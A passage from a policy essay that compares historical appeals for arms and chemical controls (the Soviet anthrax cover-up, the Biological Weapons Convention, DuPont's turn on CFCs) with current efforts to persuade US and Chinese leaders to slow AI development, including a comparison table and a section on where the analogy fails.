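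In 1979 someone at a military plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter and nobody replaced it. Anthrax escaped and killed 66 people by the Soviet count, and perhaps many more. The government blamed contaminated meat, as *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* describes. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it because they had no right to inspect the plant. Russia did not admit to the biological weapons program until 1992, under Boris Yeltsin.

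The lack of inspections may also have made the cheating worse. Leitenberg and his co-author, Raymond Zilinskas, think Soviet officials may have greatly expanded their anthrax program because they wrongly believed the United States was doing the same, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The suspicion had some basis, since the CIA had kept a small stock of anthrax, smallpox and other agents in violation of Nixon's order. So a president may need inspectors to check that his own agencies are complying, as well as to reassure a rival.

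Meselson still thinks an unverified treaty is better than none, because when officials consider cheating, someone will ask what happens if the other side finds out. The Soviet government evidently accepted that risk. The United States could tolerate being cheated because it had given up weapons it hardly wanted and kept its nuclear arsenal. Neither the United States nor China would be similarly protected if the other cheated on a pact to slow AI.

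Companies also affected the inspection rules. Meselson blames the drug industry's trade association for the failure to add inspections to the biological treaty. He says the association simply assumed that inspections would harm its members, and that the head of Merck later told him the company would have welcomed them. But DuPont and Monsanto lent staff to help design inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention. AI companies could do the same for a pact on the pace of AI development, since diplomats know little about how to check a training run without exposing trade secrets.

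### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont made 20% to 25% of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam packaging (Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone*, 1986). In the early 1980s the company led industry opposition to further controls and denied that the science justified them. Between 1986 and 1988 it lobbied for a binding international agreement and then for a stricter one (Smith, 1998).

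DuPont worked through Congress and the international negotiations, and did not need a private audience with President Ronald Reagan. Reagan approved a strong American position in 1987 over objections from some of his cabinet. The Montreal Protocol, which governments adopted that September, froze CFC production from July 1990 and aimed to halve CFC use by mid-1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*.

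Profit explains much of DuPont's change of position. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that international rules offered DuPont and a few other producers a more lucrative market in replacements. The discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation mattered too. If the United States alone had restricted CFCs, foreign producers could have kept selling them, so DuPont had good reason to prefer a treaty.

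Substitutes for CFCs were not ready when DuPont changed its position. A Greenpeace case study, *Du Pont*, accuses the company of suspending research on them after Reagan took office because it no longer expected regulation. In the *DuPont Position Statement on the Chlorofluorocarbon/Ozone/Greenhouse Issues* (1986), the company estimated that introducing alternatives in volume would take about five years if the necessary incentives existed. Regulation therefore helped to create the substitutes that made compliance affordable.

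Science had its clearest effect in March 1988. DuPont's chairman had just refused to stop making CFCs, saying the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Then an international team reported that ozone had fallen by as much as 3% over some densely populated areas since 1969. Within about a week, DuPont decided to phase out the chemicals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. The company's potential profits from substitutes could hardly have changed that fast, which suggests the new evidence influenced the decision. But the report also made stricter regulation more likely, so even this decision may have been partly commercial.

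Governments later tightened the treaty into a full phaseout. Scientists could detect cheating because CFCs mix into the air, whereas AI training leaves no such trace in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC. Researchers later traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

### Comparing the four appeals

| | Einstein | Bohr | Meselson | DuPont |
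|---|---|---|---|---|
| **How narrow was the request?** | Narrow: a contact, ore and donors | Broad: tell Moscow, then negotiate control | Narrow: one class of weapon | Narrow: one family of chemicals |
| **What did the leader gain?** | Protection against a German bomb | Possible future trust, at the risk of losing a secret | Credit and less criticism | A safer ozone layer, with industry support |
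| **Did an insider carry it?** | Yes, Sachs | Yes, Frankfurter, who lacked clearance | Yes, Kissinger | Not needed; DuPont lobbied openly |
| **Could others check compliance?** | Not needed | Only with very intrusive inspection | No | Mostly |
| **What did giving up the technology cost?** | Nothing | A large military advantage | Little | A moderate amount, less once substitutes arrived |

Einstein, Bohr and Meselson each got a hearing through an insider, so access cannot explain why only Bohr failed. How much the leader had to give up fits the results better. Being able to check compliance seems to matter more after an agreement than before it, since Nixon signed a treaty that nobody could verify and the Soviet Union broke it. But these are four famous cases, and many other appeals to presidents probably failed without leaving much of a record. Several of the five factors also point the same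 way in each case, so we cannot tell how much each one mattered.

The incident channel of September 2026 resembles the successful requests. It is narrow, Trump and Xi gave up no technology for it, and Bessent, an insider, proposed it to the Chinese. A promise not to use AI for biological weapons would be similar, because both countries have already renounced such weapons. Altman's common rules for the two countries look more like Bohr's plan, since they would require Washington to risk its lead and both countries to accept inspectors.

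Altman's talk of a Nobel Prize is a reasonable tactic in light of Nixon's behavior. But Nixon wanted credit for a decision that his defense secretary already favored and that required him to give up little. Trump calls AI a golden goose, and the prize would have to outweigh that. The lab leaders also lack an equivalent of Kissinger. Huang, whom Trump listened to, argued against them. Bessent is probably the best person for them to persuade, preferably in writing, given what happened to Bohr's ideas on their way to Bush.

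### Where the analogy fails

None of the four appeals required persuading the leaders of two rival powers. Einstein and Meselson had to persuade only their own president, and Nixon gave up biological weapons before there was a treaty. The closest equivalent today would be an American slowdown that did not wait for China. Amodei supports such a slowdown only to the extent that American companies are ahead.

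AI is also much more valuable commercially than anthrax, which had no market. CFCs did sell, but other chemicals could also keep food cold and make cheap foam.

Earlier agreements also had more time to work. The freeze on CFC production began almost three years after governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. At the rate of progress Parshall assumes, the computing power needed to train an equally good AI model would fall to about a twentieth of its original level in that time, so a compute limit that took as long to start would already be badly out of date.

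In 1944 the United States and Britain controlled the only project close to producing an atomic bomb, and in 1987 a few large companies made most CFCs. Control of the most capable AI is similarly concentrated, but slightly weaker open-weight models are already on computers around the world, and no government can shut them all down the way it could shut down a chemical plant.

DuPont is the closest precedent for a company asking for limits on its own product. It promised to phase out CFCs completely, which was more than the treaty then required. It could do so because its chemists had a good idea of what would replace CFCs and how long the work would take. For the AI labs, the equivalent of those substitutes would be a superhuman AI that people can reliably control, and nobody knows how to build one or can promise one within five years.
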